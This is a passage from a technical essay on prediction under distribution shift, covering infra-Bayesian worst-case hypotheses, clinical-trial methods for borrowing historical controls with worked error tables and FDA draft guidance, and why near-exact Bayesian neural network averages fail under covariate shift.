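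These rules closely resemble the robust estimators discussed earlier. Under the cutoff rule, the less trusted data can move the answer at most τ away from T, much as Huber's loss limits the influence of an outlier. Under the other rule, their influence grows until |Z| = √τ and then falls towards zero, as with a redescending estimator. Unlike Huber's estimator and the biweight, which rely on the majority of the data, these rules require the researcher to decide beforehand which data to trust. When the trusted estimate had twice the variance of the pooled one, either rule could be tuned so that its worst-case risk was at most about 50 per cent above that of the best rule for each λ. Andrews and colleagues leave the researcher to decide whether that increase in risk is acceptable.

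### Enlarging the list or bounding the error

Many Bayesians see BMA's failure under misspecification as a reason to improve the list of models. Minka proposes applying BMA to all weighted combinations of the models, which gives the correct majority vote for the circles. At the tenth hospital, the analyst could replace the rates of 60 and 80 per cent with one model that allows any rate. With a uniform prior, 70 correct readings out of 100 give a prediction of 69.6 per cent, and more images bring the prediction closer to the true rate. The variance formula of Oelrich and colleagues supports Gelman's preference for such larger models, since neighbouring models in a continuous family make similar predictions and their Bayes factors vary less.

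But enlarging the model works only if the analyst thinks of what is missing. If the share of blurred images changes from month to month, a model with one constant rate is wrong again. Analysts can compare a model's predictions with the data and add what they find missing, but they cannot find changes that occur only in deployment by checking against source data. Each addition also needs a prior, and the data may be unable to revise it.

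In AI alignment, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel raised the objection in a more general form when they introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An agent is part of the world it models, and the world is more complicated than any complete description that the agent could store and compute. The truth may therefore lie outside every set of fully specified models that anyone can write down. In their framework, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set,

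max over policies of min over P in the set of E_P[U].

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about the tenth hospital might be that the program correctly reads 90 per cent of clear images and 50 per cent of blurred ones, and that at most half of each month's images are blurred, with nothing else specified. If the hypothesis is true, expected accuracy is at least 70 per cent every month, however the mix varies. Updating each distribution consistent with such a hypothesis separately can make an agent abandon a plan that was optimal at the start, so Kosoy and Appel's update rule also tracks the utility at stake in events that did not occur.

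A Bayesian can reply that the truth must still satisfy at least one of these partial hypotheses. If 80 per cent of the images are blurred, exceeding the limit of one half, accuracy falls to 58 per cent and the guarantee fails. Kosoy and Appel's requirement is easier to meet because they ask for less than a complete description of the world, but someone must still choose the limit. A loose limit makes the guarantee too weak to use. With no limit, the hypothesis guarantees only 50 per cent accuracy.

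Robust statisticians have the same difficulty choosing the size of a neighbourhood. Suppose the reference distribution for a new site's true value is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among all distributions within a KL divergence of K from the reference, the largest possible mean is √(2K). With K = 2, a worst-case analysis covers shifts of the mean up to 2. A shift to 4 with the same spread has a divergence of 8, so the analysis gives no guarantee for it. Raising K to 8 would cover that shift, but the managers would then have to plan for a mean anywhere from −4 to 4. They can't determine which radius to use from the nine source sites' results, but they might be able to from records of how far earlier deployments departed from their trials.

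## Simulations of clinical trials that borrow outside data

Planners of clinical trials often have to decide how much to rely on outside results. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the existing treatment. Earlier trials often had control groups with the same disease. Adding those patients to the new control group, which statisticians call borrowing, makes the comparison more precise. Borrowing appeals most in rare diseases and in children, where patients are few. The risk is drift, a difference between the true outcomes of the earlier and the new controls. The analyst can check for drift as the trial's data come in, because the new trial has its own control patients, who serve the same purpose as labelled cases from the tenth site.

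### Four ways to count earlier patients

Suppose 30 of 100 control patients in an earlier trial responded to the standard treatment, and the new trial has 20 control patients. The analyst wants to estimate θ, the response rate among the new controls.

Test-then-pool is the simplest adaptive method. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* defines it as a two-sided Fisher's exact test of whether the two control groups have the same response rate, at a significance level fixed in advance. If the test finds no significant difference, the analyst pools the two groups and counts every patient equally. Otherwise, the analyst ignores the earlier patients.

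A power prior discounts the earlier patients by a fixed amount. It raises their likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

p(θ | D_H, α) ∝ L(θ | D_H)^α π₀(θ),

where D_H is the earlier data and π₀ is a prior for θ from before the earlier trial. With α = 0.2, the 100 patients count as 20, of whom 6 responded. *An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* uses such a prior in a trial that runs in stages. A drug that succeeds in one stage joins the control treatment in the next, and its earlier patients provide the history.

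The robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014, starts by fitting a hierarchical model to all the earlier trials. From the variation between those trials, the model predicts the control outcome in a new one. Schmidli and colleagues then mixed this prediction with a vague prior. In the notation of *hdbayes* (2025), a software package for such analyses,

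π(θ) = γ π_MAP(θ) + (1 − γ) π_vague(θ),

where γ is the weight on the earlier data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models. Under one the analyst borrows from the earlier controls and under the other the analyst ignores them, so 1 − γ measures scepticism about the history.

Multisource exchangeability models, proposed by Kaizer and colleagues in 2018, apply Bayesian model averaging directly. The analyst lists the ways in which the trials could share a true mean. With a new trial and two earlier ones there are five: all three share it, one of three possible pairs does, or none do. With five earlier trials there are 203. Each arrangement is a transfer model with its own posterior probability. The probability that earlier trial s shares the new trial's mean is the sum over the arrangements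 in which it does:

αₛ = Σₖ p(Mₖ | D) × [1 if θₛ = θ₀ under Mₖ, otherwise 0].

Multisource exchangeability models give each source its own weight. An ordinary hierarchical model has one parameter for variation across all sources, so one discordant source reduces borrowing from the rest. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* makes this argument for trials that test one drug in several types of disease.

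With one earlier trial, the exchangeability model and the mixture prior can be the same thing. If the informative part of the mixture is the posterior from the earlier data, the Bayes factor between "same mean" and "different means" equals the ratio that updates γ. Both are the probability of the new data given the earlier data, divided by the probability of the new data under the vague prior.

### One calculation with twenty patients

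The Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean is a/(a + b), is a convenient prior for response rates. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a and b as pseudo-counts of responders and non-responders, and their sum as the prior's effective sample size. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and updating it with the earlier trial's data gives Beta(31, 71). In this example, the mixture initially gives these two distributions equal weight.

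If 10 of the 20 new controls respond, the informative part gives that result a probability of 0.040. The uniform part gives every count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21, or 0.048. The updated weight on the earlier data is therefore 0.040/(0.040 + 0.048), or about 0.45. The estimate of θ is 0.45 times the informative part's posterior mean, 0.336, plus 0.55 times the uniform part's, 0.5. The table repeats this calculation for other results and adds a power prior with α = 0.2 and test-then-pool at the 5 per cent level.

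| New controls who respond | Weight on earlier data | Mixture | Power prior | Test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (30%) | 0.79 | 30.6% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| 8 (40%) | 0.71 | 34.6% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| 10 (50%) | 0.45 | 42.6% | 40.5% | 33.3% |
| 12 (60%) | 0.13 | 55.9% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 14 (70%) | 0.01 | 67.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

The mixture's estimate differs most from the observed rate, by 7.4 points, when 10 patients respond. With 14 responders the gap is 2.3 points, and most of that comes from the uniform component. This is the same redescending pattern as in the nine sites, except that the discordant result is now the earlier trial. A single heavy-tailed prior can also produce this pattern, as Pericchi and Perez (2026) show for a Cauchy prior in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*.

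The power prior keeps borrowing from the outside data however much the new results differ, because its discount does not depend on them. Test-then-pool stops borrowing entirely once the test finds a significant difference. With 10 responders, Fisher's test gives p = 0.12 and the estimate is 33 per cent. With 11, p falls to 0.04 and the estimate is 55 per cent, so one more responder raises the estimate by 22 percentage points.

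The effective number of borrowed patients also depends on the result. *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026) describes the usual measure, the posterior's effective sample size minus the number of new patients. If we match each posterior to the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, the mixture borrows about 41 patients when 6 of the 20 new controls respond and about −3 when 10 do. The negative number means the posterior is wider than the 20 new patients alone would make it, because it has one peak near 34 per cent and another near 50. Viele notes that negative values occur and advises against treating the measure as absolute.

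### Error as the drift grows

The planner has to choose a method before seeing the trial's result, so they need to know how it performs on average. For this example, we can compute the averages exactly by keeping the earlier result at 30 of 100, fixing a true rate for the new controls, and weighting each possible count of responders by its binomial probability. The next table gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance variation, in percentage points.

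| True rate in new controls | No borrowing | Mixture | Test-then-pool | Power prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| 60% | 11.0 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 70% | 10.2 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 20.6 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 25.6 |

All three methods roughly halve the error when there is no drift. The two adaptive methods have their largest errors at a moderate drift of 20 to 30 points, but by 50 points their errors fall close to the error without borrowing. The fixed power prior has the lowest error of the four at drifts of 10 and 20 points, but its error keeps rising at larger drifts. The mixture's bias peaks at a smaller drift than its total error does. This peak is at a true rate of 50 per cent, where the mixture's estimate is on average 5 points too low.

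Moderate drift is harmful because 20 patients are too few to detect it reliably. When the true rate is 50 per cent, Fisher's test misses the 20-point difference in 59 per cent of trials, and the analyst pools the data. At 60 per cent, the test still misses the difference in 24 per cent of trials. Which drifts count as moderate depends on the size of the new control group. The most harmful drifts here are about two to three times the standard error of the new controls' observed rate, and a larger group would make the same drift easier to detect.

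Statisticians have known about this trade-off for some time. Viele (2013) reviewed the issues in historical borrowing and compared several methods for practitioners. In his 2026 guide, he explains that, as a general rule, stronger borrowing gives larger benefits over a narrower range of drift and does more harm outside that range. He also warns against methods that set the weight by applying a chosen formula to the observed gap between old and new data. With some of these formulas, a trial can fail to show that a drug works even though a slightly worse result would have succeeded because it was closer to the earlier data.

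### A neutral comparison

Authors who propose a borrowing method usually also run the simulations that test it, and their results tend to favour it. In *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, Jesse, Uschner and colleagues (2026) compare three existing methods and do not propose a new one. All three methods use patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, such as age or disease severity.

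Two of them begin by reweighting the earlier controls. A logistic regression estimates each patient's propensity score e, the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the new trial, and each earlier patient gets the weight e/(1 − e). This corrects for covariate shift in the same way as reweighting clear and blurred X-ray images. The weights also make the earlier controls count, in total, for about as many patients as the new control group.

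After the reweighting, the first method uses multisource exchangeability models with equal prior probabilities. This version raises trial s's likelihood to the power αₛ instead of averaging the separate posteriors. In the example above, a probability of 0.45 would make the 100 earlier patients count as 45. If half the new controls respond, the estimate would be 36.5 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for the true average. The second method, also applied after reweighting, is the commensurate prior. It draws the new control mean from a normal distribution centred on the earlier mean and estimates that distribution's width from the data. The third method predicts outcomes without reweighting, using Bayesian additive regression trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. These can separate the old and new trials if their outcomes differ.

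Jesse and colleagues simulated a trial with 60 treated patients and 30 controls, plus one earlier control group of 30, 60 or 120. Outcomes had a standard deviation of 9, and the treatment effect was 0, 3.5 or 4.5. They shifted the earlier controls by up to 3 units in either direction through a measured characteristic, an unmeasured one, or both in the same direction. This gave 1,116 scenarios, each with 2,000 simulated data sets. The target rate of false positives, in which an ineffective treatment appears effective, was 2.5 per cent.

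| Average result | Commensurate prior | Exchangeability models | Regression trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power gain with no unmeasured shift | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| False positives with an unmeasured shift of 3 that makes controls look worse | 6.2% | 3.7% | Little or no increase |

For the commensurate prior, the false positive rate rose with the unmeasured shift, from 2.9 per cent at zero to 4.1 at one unit, 5.1 at two and 6.2 at three. The method that gained the most power also had the largest increase in false positives. Shifts in the other direction made false positives rarer but reduced power, though at one unit power was still higher than in a trial without borrowing.

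Jesse and colleagues suspect that the regression trees hardly borrow from the earlier controls, although they appear to increase power with almost no drawback. Their gain was 7.9 per cent with 30 earlier controls and 7.6 per cent with 120, whereas a method that used those patients should gain more when there are more of them. The gain probably comes from better adjustment for patients' characteristics within the new trial, which the benchmark analysis left out. Part of the other methods' measured gain may also come from this adjustment rather than from the earlier patients.

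Shifts in the measured characteristic had no obvious effect on false positives for any method. They reduced power, most clearly for the commensurate prior, because uneven weights make the estimate depend on fewer patients. Reweighting adjusted for the covariate shift that the researchers had recorded, but only the outcomes could reveal an unmeasured shift. Jesse and colleagues list possible sources of unmeasured shifts, including changes in standard care, different hospitals, and different chances of receiving the new drug, which affect patients' expectations.

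False positives were still rising at the largest shift, so these results do not show whether every adaptive method does worst at moderate conflict. With 30 controls and a standard deviation of 9, the new control mean has a standard error of 1.64, so a shift of 3 is about 1.8 standard errors. This matches the 50 per cent row in the earlier table, where the mixture's error was also still rising. A simulation would need shifts two or three times as large to show whether false positives fall again under the commensurate prior.

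### Power without more false positives

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) showed that a sponsor typically cannot tune a borrowing method to keep the extra power while holding false positives at 2.5 per cent.

Suppose a new trial will estimate a drug's effect with a standard error of 1. Under the usual test, an analyst claims a benefit when the estimate exceeds 1.96. An earlier study estimated the effect at 2, with a standard error of 2. If the analyst uses that result as the prior and claims a benefit when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5 per cent, the new estimate only has to exceed 1.69. Power rises from 52 to 62 per cent if the true effect is 2, but the false positive rate rises from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent if the drug does nothing. To bring that rate back to 2.5 per cent, the analyst must require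 a posterior probability of 98.6 per cent. The new estimate must then exceed 1.96, as in the usual test, and power returns to 52 per cent.

The argument also applies to other borrowing methods. Because the earlier data are already fixed, any such method amounts to a list of the new results that would count as success. In many standard designs, a classical theorem identifies the list with the most power for a given false positive rate, and that list does not depend on the earlier data. Kopp-Schneider's (2020) slides, *The effect of prior information on frequentist properties of Bayes*, apply this argument to power priors, mixture priors, hierarchical models and test-then-pool. In these designs, a method that adapts to conflict between the earlier and new data can therefore change where the extra false positives occur, but it cannot remove them and keep the extra power.

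Bayesians accept that borrowing favourable outside data can raise the rate of false positives, but dispute the requirement to hold that rate to a fixed limit. The planners of TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, intended to use an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, as an informative prior. In *Bayesian methods* they concede that a treatment with exactly zero effect would have more than a 5 per cent chance of appearing beneficial at their 95 per cent threshold. They reply that objecting to this means objecting to any use of a favourable prior. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, which simulated a cancer trial, found a high rate of false positives and defended it on the ground that the treatment was unlikely to have no effect.

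Viele separates two quantities that people call the false positive rate. One is the probability of claiming a benefit when the drug does nothing, and the other is the probability that the drug does nothing when the trial has claimed a benefit. The second depends on how often drugs work. If the true effect in the example is drawn from the analyst's prior, about 0.3 per cent of claims are false. If half of such drugs do nothing and half have an effect of 2, 6.8 per cent of claims are false with borrowing and 4.6 per cent without. The Bayesian reply therefore depends on how accurate the prior is, and a sponsor has a reason to choose a favourable prior.

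### Choosing the weight and persuading a regulator

No formula gives γ, so statisticians usually treat it as the probability that the earlier trials are relevant, then simulate the trial under a range of drifts and adjust γ until the errors are acceptable. In the example with 10 responders out of 20, a starting weight of 0.2 gives an estimate of 47.2 per cent and a weight of 0.8 gives 37.4 per cent. Widening the vague part also favours the earlier data, as in Bartlett's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) is about how the weight and the width interact. Some newer methods set the weight from the new data, so the analyst doesn't have to justify a chosen value, but the weight then depends on the same few patients.

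In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding draft recommendations, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), mainly for trials whose primary conclusion about safety or effectiveness rests on Bayesian methods. In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, the agency statistician James Travis says sponsors should search systematically for all relevant evidence, give reasons for including or excluding each source, and keep evidence that casts doubt on the drug. He adds that the usual criterion for success, based on the false positive rate, may not suit a trial that borrows outside data. His example is REBYOTA, which prevents recurrent *Clostridioides difficile* infection by transplanting gut bacteria. Its phase 3 analysis formally incorporated data from a phase 2 trial, and the agency approved the treatment in 2022.

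The draft lets sponsors either set the threshold for success so that false positives stay at the conventional rate, as most Bayesian trials submitted to the agency have done, or agree with the agency on a prior and interpret the posterior probability directly. According to Viele, the draft discourages using the rise in false positives to measure a prior's influence, and calls this "philosophically inconsistent" when the prior already assumes an effect. Sponsors would instead show the prior's influence with other evidence, such as effective sample sizes, results under alternative priors, or a tipping-point analysis, which finds how much borrowing the trial needs to succeed. *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance*, by the consultancy Cytel, adds that sponsors should choose the discounting method before they see the results of the trials they will borrow from.

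*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls it discouraging that the FDA's draft guidance lists calibration to the false positive rate as the first approach. The trade group BIO wants the agency to state more clearly when it expects such calibration, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*. Viele asks how reviewers will hold two sponsors to the same standard when experts disagree about priors. He also points out that the agency's device centre often prefers fixed discounts to adaptive ones, reasoning that devices change in small steps and so conflict is less likely.

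### Who chooses the drift

A simulation gives a method's error at each drift it includes, but the ranking of methods also depends on how often each drift occurs in real trials, which the simulation does not measure. In the twenty-patient example, suppose the earlier controls either match the new ones exactly or differ by 30 points. The mixture has a lower average squared error than a trial without borrowing if they match more than 41 per cent of the time. Test-then-pool and the power prior need a match about 60 per cent of the time. If the drift is always 10 points, all three methods have a lower error than the trial without borrowing, and the power prior has the lowest.

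Jesse and colleagues also simulated only one earlier trial, so exchangeability models could not benefit from their main attraction, the ability to weight several sources separately. The simulation also did not model how sponsors select the earlier trial in practice. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* includes a selection step in its simulations to account for this.

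The hierarchical model behind the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior estimates real drift from the differences between earlier trials. The estimate is very imprecise when there are only two or three earlier trials, and it does not reflect any change in treatment or patients that began after the last one ended.

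## Experiments with neural networks under shift

Researchers who work with neural networks also speak of Bayesian model averaging, but they do not average over statements such as "these two trials share a mean". A neural network turns an input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into a probability for each possible answer. It multiplies the inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats these steps through several layers. Modern networks often have millions of weights. Each complete setting w of the weights is a candidate model, and the averaged prediction for a new input x is

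p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Every setting of the weights gives a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike any in the source data, although none of these candidates is an explicit transfer model. Two settings may give the same predictions for all the training images but different predictions for a blurred one. The averaged prediction for the blurred image then depends on how the prior divides probability between the two settings.

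### Single networks, ensembles and posterior samples

Ordinary training looks for the single setting of the weights w that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w), called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. If the prior for each weight is normal and centred on zero, log p(w) penalises large weights. It pulls a weight to zero unless another value improves the fit to the training data.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks usually reach different solutions, and the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of their predicted probabilities.

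Posterior sampling draws weight settings w₁, …, w_S from p(w | D) and averages the predictions over the draws. The most accurate method in common use is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density and records its position at intervals. With enough computation, the recorded positions are draws from the true posterior. Most researchers lack the computing power to do this for a large network, so they use approximations that need less computation.

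### The early case for averaging

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared such methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and knew of no earlier broad comparison. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested the classifiers on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The next table gives medians over the distorted test sets. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the calibration error is the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Lower is better for both.

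| Method | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Brier score, ImageNet | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Recalibration here means rescaling the network's confidence by a constant chosen on held-out data from the training distribution. It worked well without shift and less well as the shift grew. On an advertising dataset, the recalibrated network had a slightly worse Brier score under shift than the original network.

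Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong shifts, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. However, one approximate Bayesian method did best on handwritten digits, and another overtook the ensemble on the advertising data at the strongest shifts. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift increased. In a test on bacterial DNA that included unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9.

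Ovadia and colleagues classed ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, but other researchers saw them as a rough approximation to the Bayesian average. On that view, a better approximation should be even more robust.

### A better approximation with worse results

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to sample from neural network posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). A single sample could take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they offered the method as a research tool, not for practical use. Some individual weights still differed between separate runs, but the distributions matched closely for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, so the samples are close to exact for most predictions.

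On ordinary test data, the near-exact average beat both single networks and deep ensembles, but under shift it did surprisingly badly. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, gives the most striking case. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, which a person could still recognise easily, the Bayesian average classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a single trained network. On unaltered images, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points better.

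The follow-up repeated the comparison on smaller networks. The next table shows accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for a small network in which every input connects to every unit of the first layer. The middle row is for an approximation that takes little compute and gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

| Method | Unaltered | Random noise | Motion blur | Rescaling | Brightness | Stripe |
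|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Approximate Bayesian average | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Near-exact Bayesian average | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The near-exact average, the crude approximation and the single network score within a point of each other on unaltered digits. The near-exact average scores 27 points below the single network under noise and 28 points below it under a change in brightness. The crude approximation matches or beats the near-exact average in every altered test.

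Such a loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the Bayesian average's probabilities still reflected its uncertainty well. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, these probabilities were on average better than a single network's, but much worse than an ensemble's under strong distortion. For the larger network behind the 44 per cent figure, they were slightly worse on average than a single network's at the highest distortion strength.

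### Dead pixels

The explanation begins with the corners of the digit images, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. A unit in the first layer computes

z = φ(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b),

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight, b is a constant and φ is the non-linear function. If xᵢ is zero in every training image, the product xᵢwᵢ is zero whatever the weight, and the training data contain no information about wᵢ.

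Lemma 1 of the paper states the consequence. Let W₋ be all the other weights, and suppose that the prior treats wᵢ as independent of them, so that p(W) = p(W₋) p(wᵢ). The likelihood does not involve wᵢ, so

p(W | D) = [p(D | W₋) p(W₋) / Z] × p(wᵢ) = p(W₋ | D) p(wᵢ),

where Z is a constant. The posterior for wᵢ equals its prior, as it does for any quantity that the source data cannot identify. Ordinary training instead sets wᵢ to the value where the prior is highest, which is zero.

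The single network gives the corner pixels zero weight, while each posterior draw gives them random weights. This difference has no effect as long as the corners stay black, but if a faulty camera adds noise to every pixel, the posterior draws pass on the noise from the corners. In the digit experiments, the prior standard deviation was 0.1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. If 100 pixels are black in every training image, noise in those pixels adds a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3 to the input of each first-layer unit in a posterior draw.

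In a linear model, these amounts cancel in the average because they are as often negative as positive, and the Bayesian average makes the same prediction as the MAP solution. But networks commonly use a function φ that replaces negative values with zero, which prevents this cancellation. For example, if a unit's other inputs add up to −1, it should output 0, but with random additions of standard deviation 3, its average output is 0.76. Later layers receive this spurious signal from many units at once. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a large enough value in a dead pixel makes each sampled network's answer depend only on its random weights and not on the rest of the image.

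Dead pixels are easy to find and remove, but the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. If noise then makes the pixels differ, the difference between their weights affects the predictions. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so they avoid the problem with dead corner pixels, but it still occurs when a weighted sum of the pixels within a patch is constant across all patches.

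This account predicts that noise should do more harm than moving a digit sideways, because noise breaks the constant relations while a sideways move leaves the patches mostly unchanged. With a convolutional network on MNIST, the Bayesian averages did badly under noise and were most competitive on unaltered digits and under geometric changes. Fog and brightness also caused severe losses, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to a separate weakness. Both distortions shift the average pixel value, which changes the output of each filter (a set of weights applied to every patch) in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights. To test the constant relations more directly, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the single network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation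 affected both about equally.

The mechanism also explains why Bayesian averaging performs poorly with small training sets even without a shift, since a few images provide no data along many directions. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average scored 53.4 per cent and the single network 66.4 per cent. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90 per cent.

The posterior fails in these experiments because it does not concentrate, unlike in Minka's overlapping circles example, where it concentrates on one wrong model. The settings being averaged include one that also does well under shift, and ordinary training finds it, but most of the posterior probability is on settings that do well only on the training distribution.

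An ensemble avoids the problem because each member is a MAP solution, with the untested weights at or near zero. Its success in 2019 therefore did not prove that a faithful Bayesian average would succeed. The untested weights are small because of the penalty on large weights or small starting weights, not because of the data. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without the penalty, robustness suffered little, but only because the starting weights were small. Larger starting weights made most distortions more harmful. Setting an untested weight to zero assumes that new variation in the inputs is irrelevant to the answer. This is right for camera noise, but would be wrong if people at the deployment site wrote part of each digit in a corner.

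### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues then built that assumption into the prior. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Their *EmpCov* prior for the first-layer weights is

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs vary widely, the weights can take a wide range of values. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so draws from the posterior stay close to zero. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

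For a convolutional network on MNIST, the *EmpCov* prior raised accuracy under random noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, and under another kind of noise from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent. It helped little with fog or changes in brightness. A second prior, which pulls the sum of the weights in each first-layer filter towards zero, greatly improved accuracy in those two cases but did not help with random noise. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, *EmpCov* made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles overall, although it was less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast. Izmailov and colleagues did not try *EmpCov* on the larger network that had scored 44 per cent, so the experiments do not show how much of that 25-point gap it would close.

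Replacing the normal prior for the weights with a heavy-tailed one did not make the Bayesian model average robust to every shift. Student's t-distribution protects an estimate from outliers when it describes errors in the data. With it as the prior for the weights, the model average matched or beat the single network under geometric changes but still did badly under noise, fog and changes in brightness.

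Some of these results reverse under a different kind of shift. In one experiment, ten extra pixels in each training image revealed the correct digit, and the test images lacked them. With a convolutional network, the Bayesian average scored 64.3 per cent, compared with 48.6 for the single network and 73.0 for the ensemble. The *EmpCov* prior barely changed the Bayesian score, raising it to 64.4, and with the fully connected network it lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. *EmpCov* works when variation in the training data is a good guide to what will matter after the shift.

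In the earlier HMC paper, Izmailov and colleagues found that the scale of the prior made little difference to performance. Lemma 1 shows why such a finding can be misleading. Untested weights have no effect on inputs like those in training, so a test without shift cannot reveal that their prior is bad.

### Sleeping mice and rats

Real shifts usually change several things at once, unlike digital noise and pixelation, which are convenient for experiments. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, studied programs that label each four-second window of a rodent's electrical recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the programs on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on 36 recordings from other ordinary mice and 50 from five shifted cohorts.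 One cohort consisted of mice with a form of narcolepsy. The other four, including one of rats, came from three outside laboratories.

The study compared nine approximate methods on two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. Six of the methods work around a single solution:

- Laplace fits a normal distribution to the last layer's weights.
- SWA averages the weights along the final stretch of training.
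- SWAG adds a normal distribution around the SWA average and samples from it.
- MFVI gives every weight its own normal distribution, and VGD gives all the weights one fixed spread.
- SGLD adds random noise to the training steps and keeps the settings it passes through.

The remaining three average over ten independently trained networks. They are the deep ensemble and the ensemble versions of SWA and SWAG.

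The table gives F1 and Brier scores as percentages. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, is averaged over the three sleep stages so that rare stages count as much as common ones. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for ordinary mice and the figure after it is the average over the shifted cohorts.

| Method | U-Sleep F1 | U-Sleep Brier | CNN-GRU F1 | CNN-GRU Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7 → 76.0 | 9.4 → 24.2 | 90.5 → 77.1 | 8.1 → 21.5 |
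| Laplace | 89.7 → 76.0 | 9.4 → 24.2 | 90.5 → 77.1 | 8.1 → 21.5 |
| SWA | 91.5 → 78.0 | 7.1 → 21.7 | 91.7 → 77.2 | 6.9 → 21.2 |
| SWAG | 91.7 → 79.2 | 6.9 → 19.8 | 91.8 → 78.8 | 6.9 → 19.5 |
| VGD | 90.6 → 75.2 | 9.1 → 25.7 | 91.5 → 79.2 | 7.4 → 18.8 |
| MFVI | 90.5 → 79.6 | 9.9 → 22.6 | 90.8 → 77.4 | 8.5 → 20.2 |
| SGLD | 91.7 → 80.6 | 7.2 → 19.4 | 91.2 → 78.7 | 7.4 → 19.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 → 82.1 | 7.0 → 16.2 | 91.3 → 79.7 | 7.3 → 18.7 |
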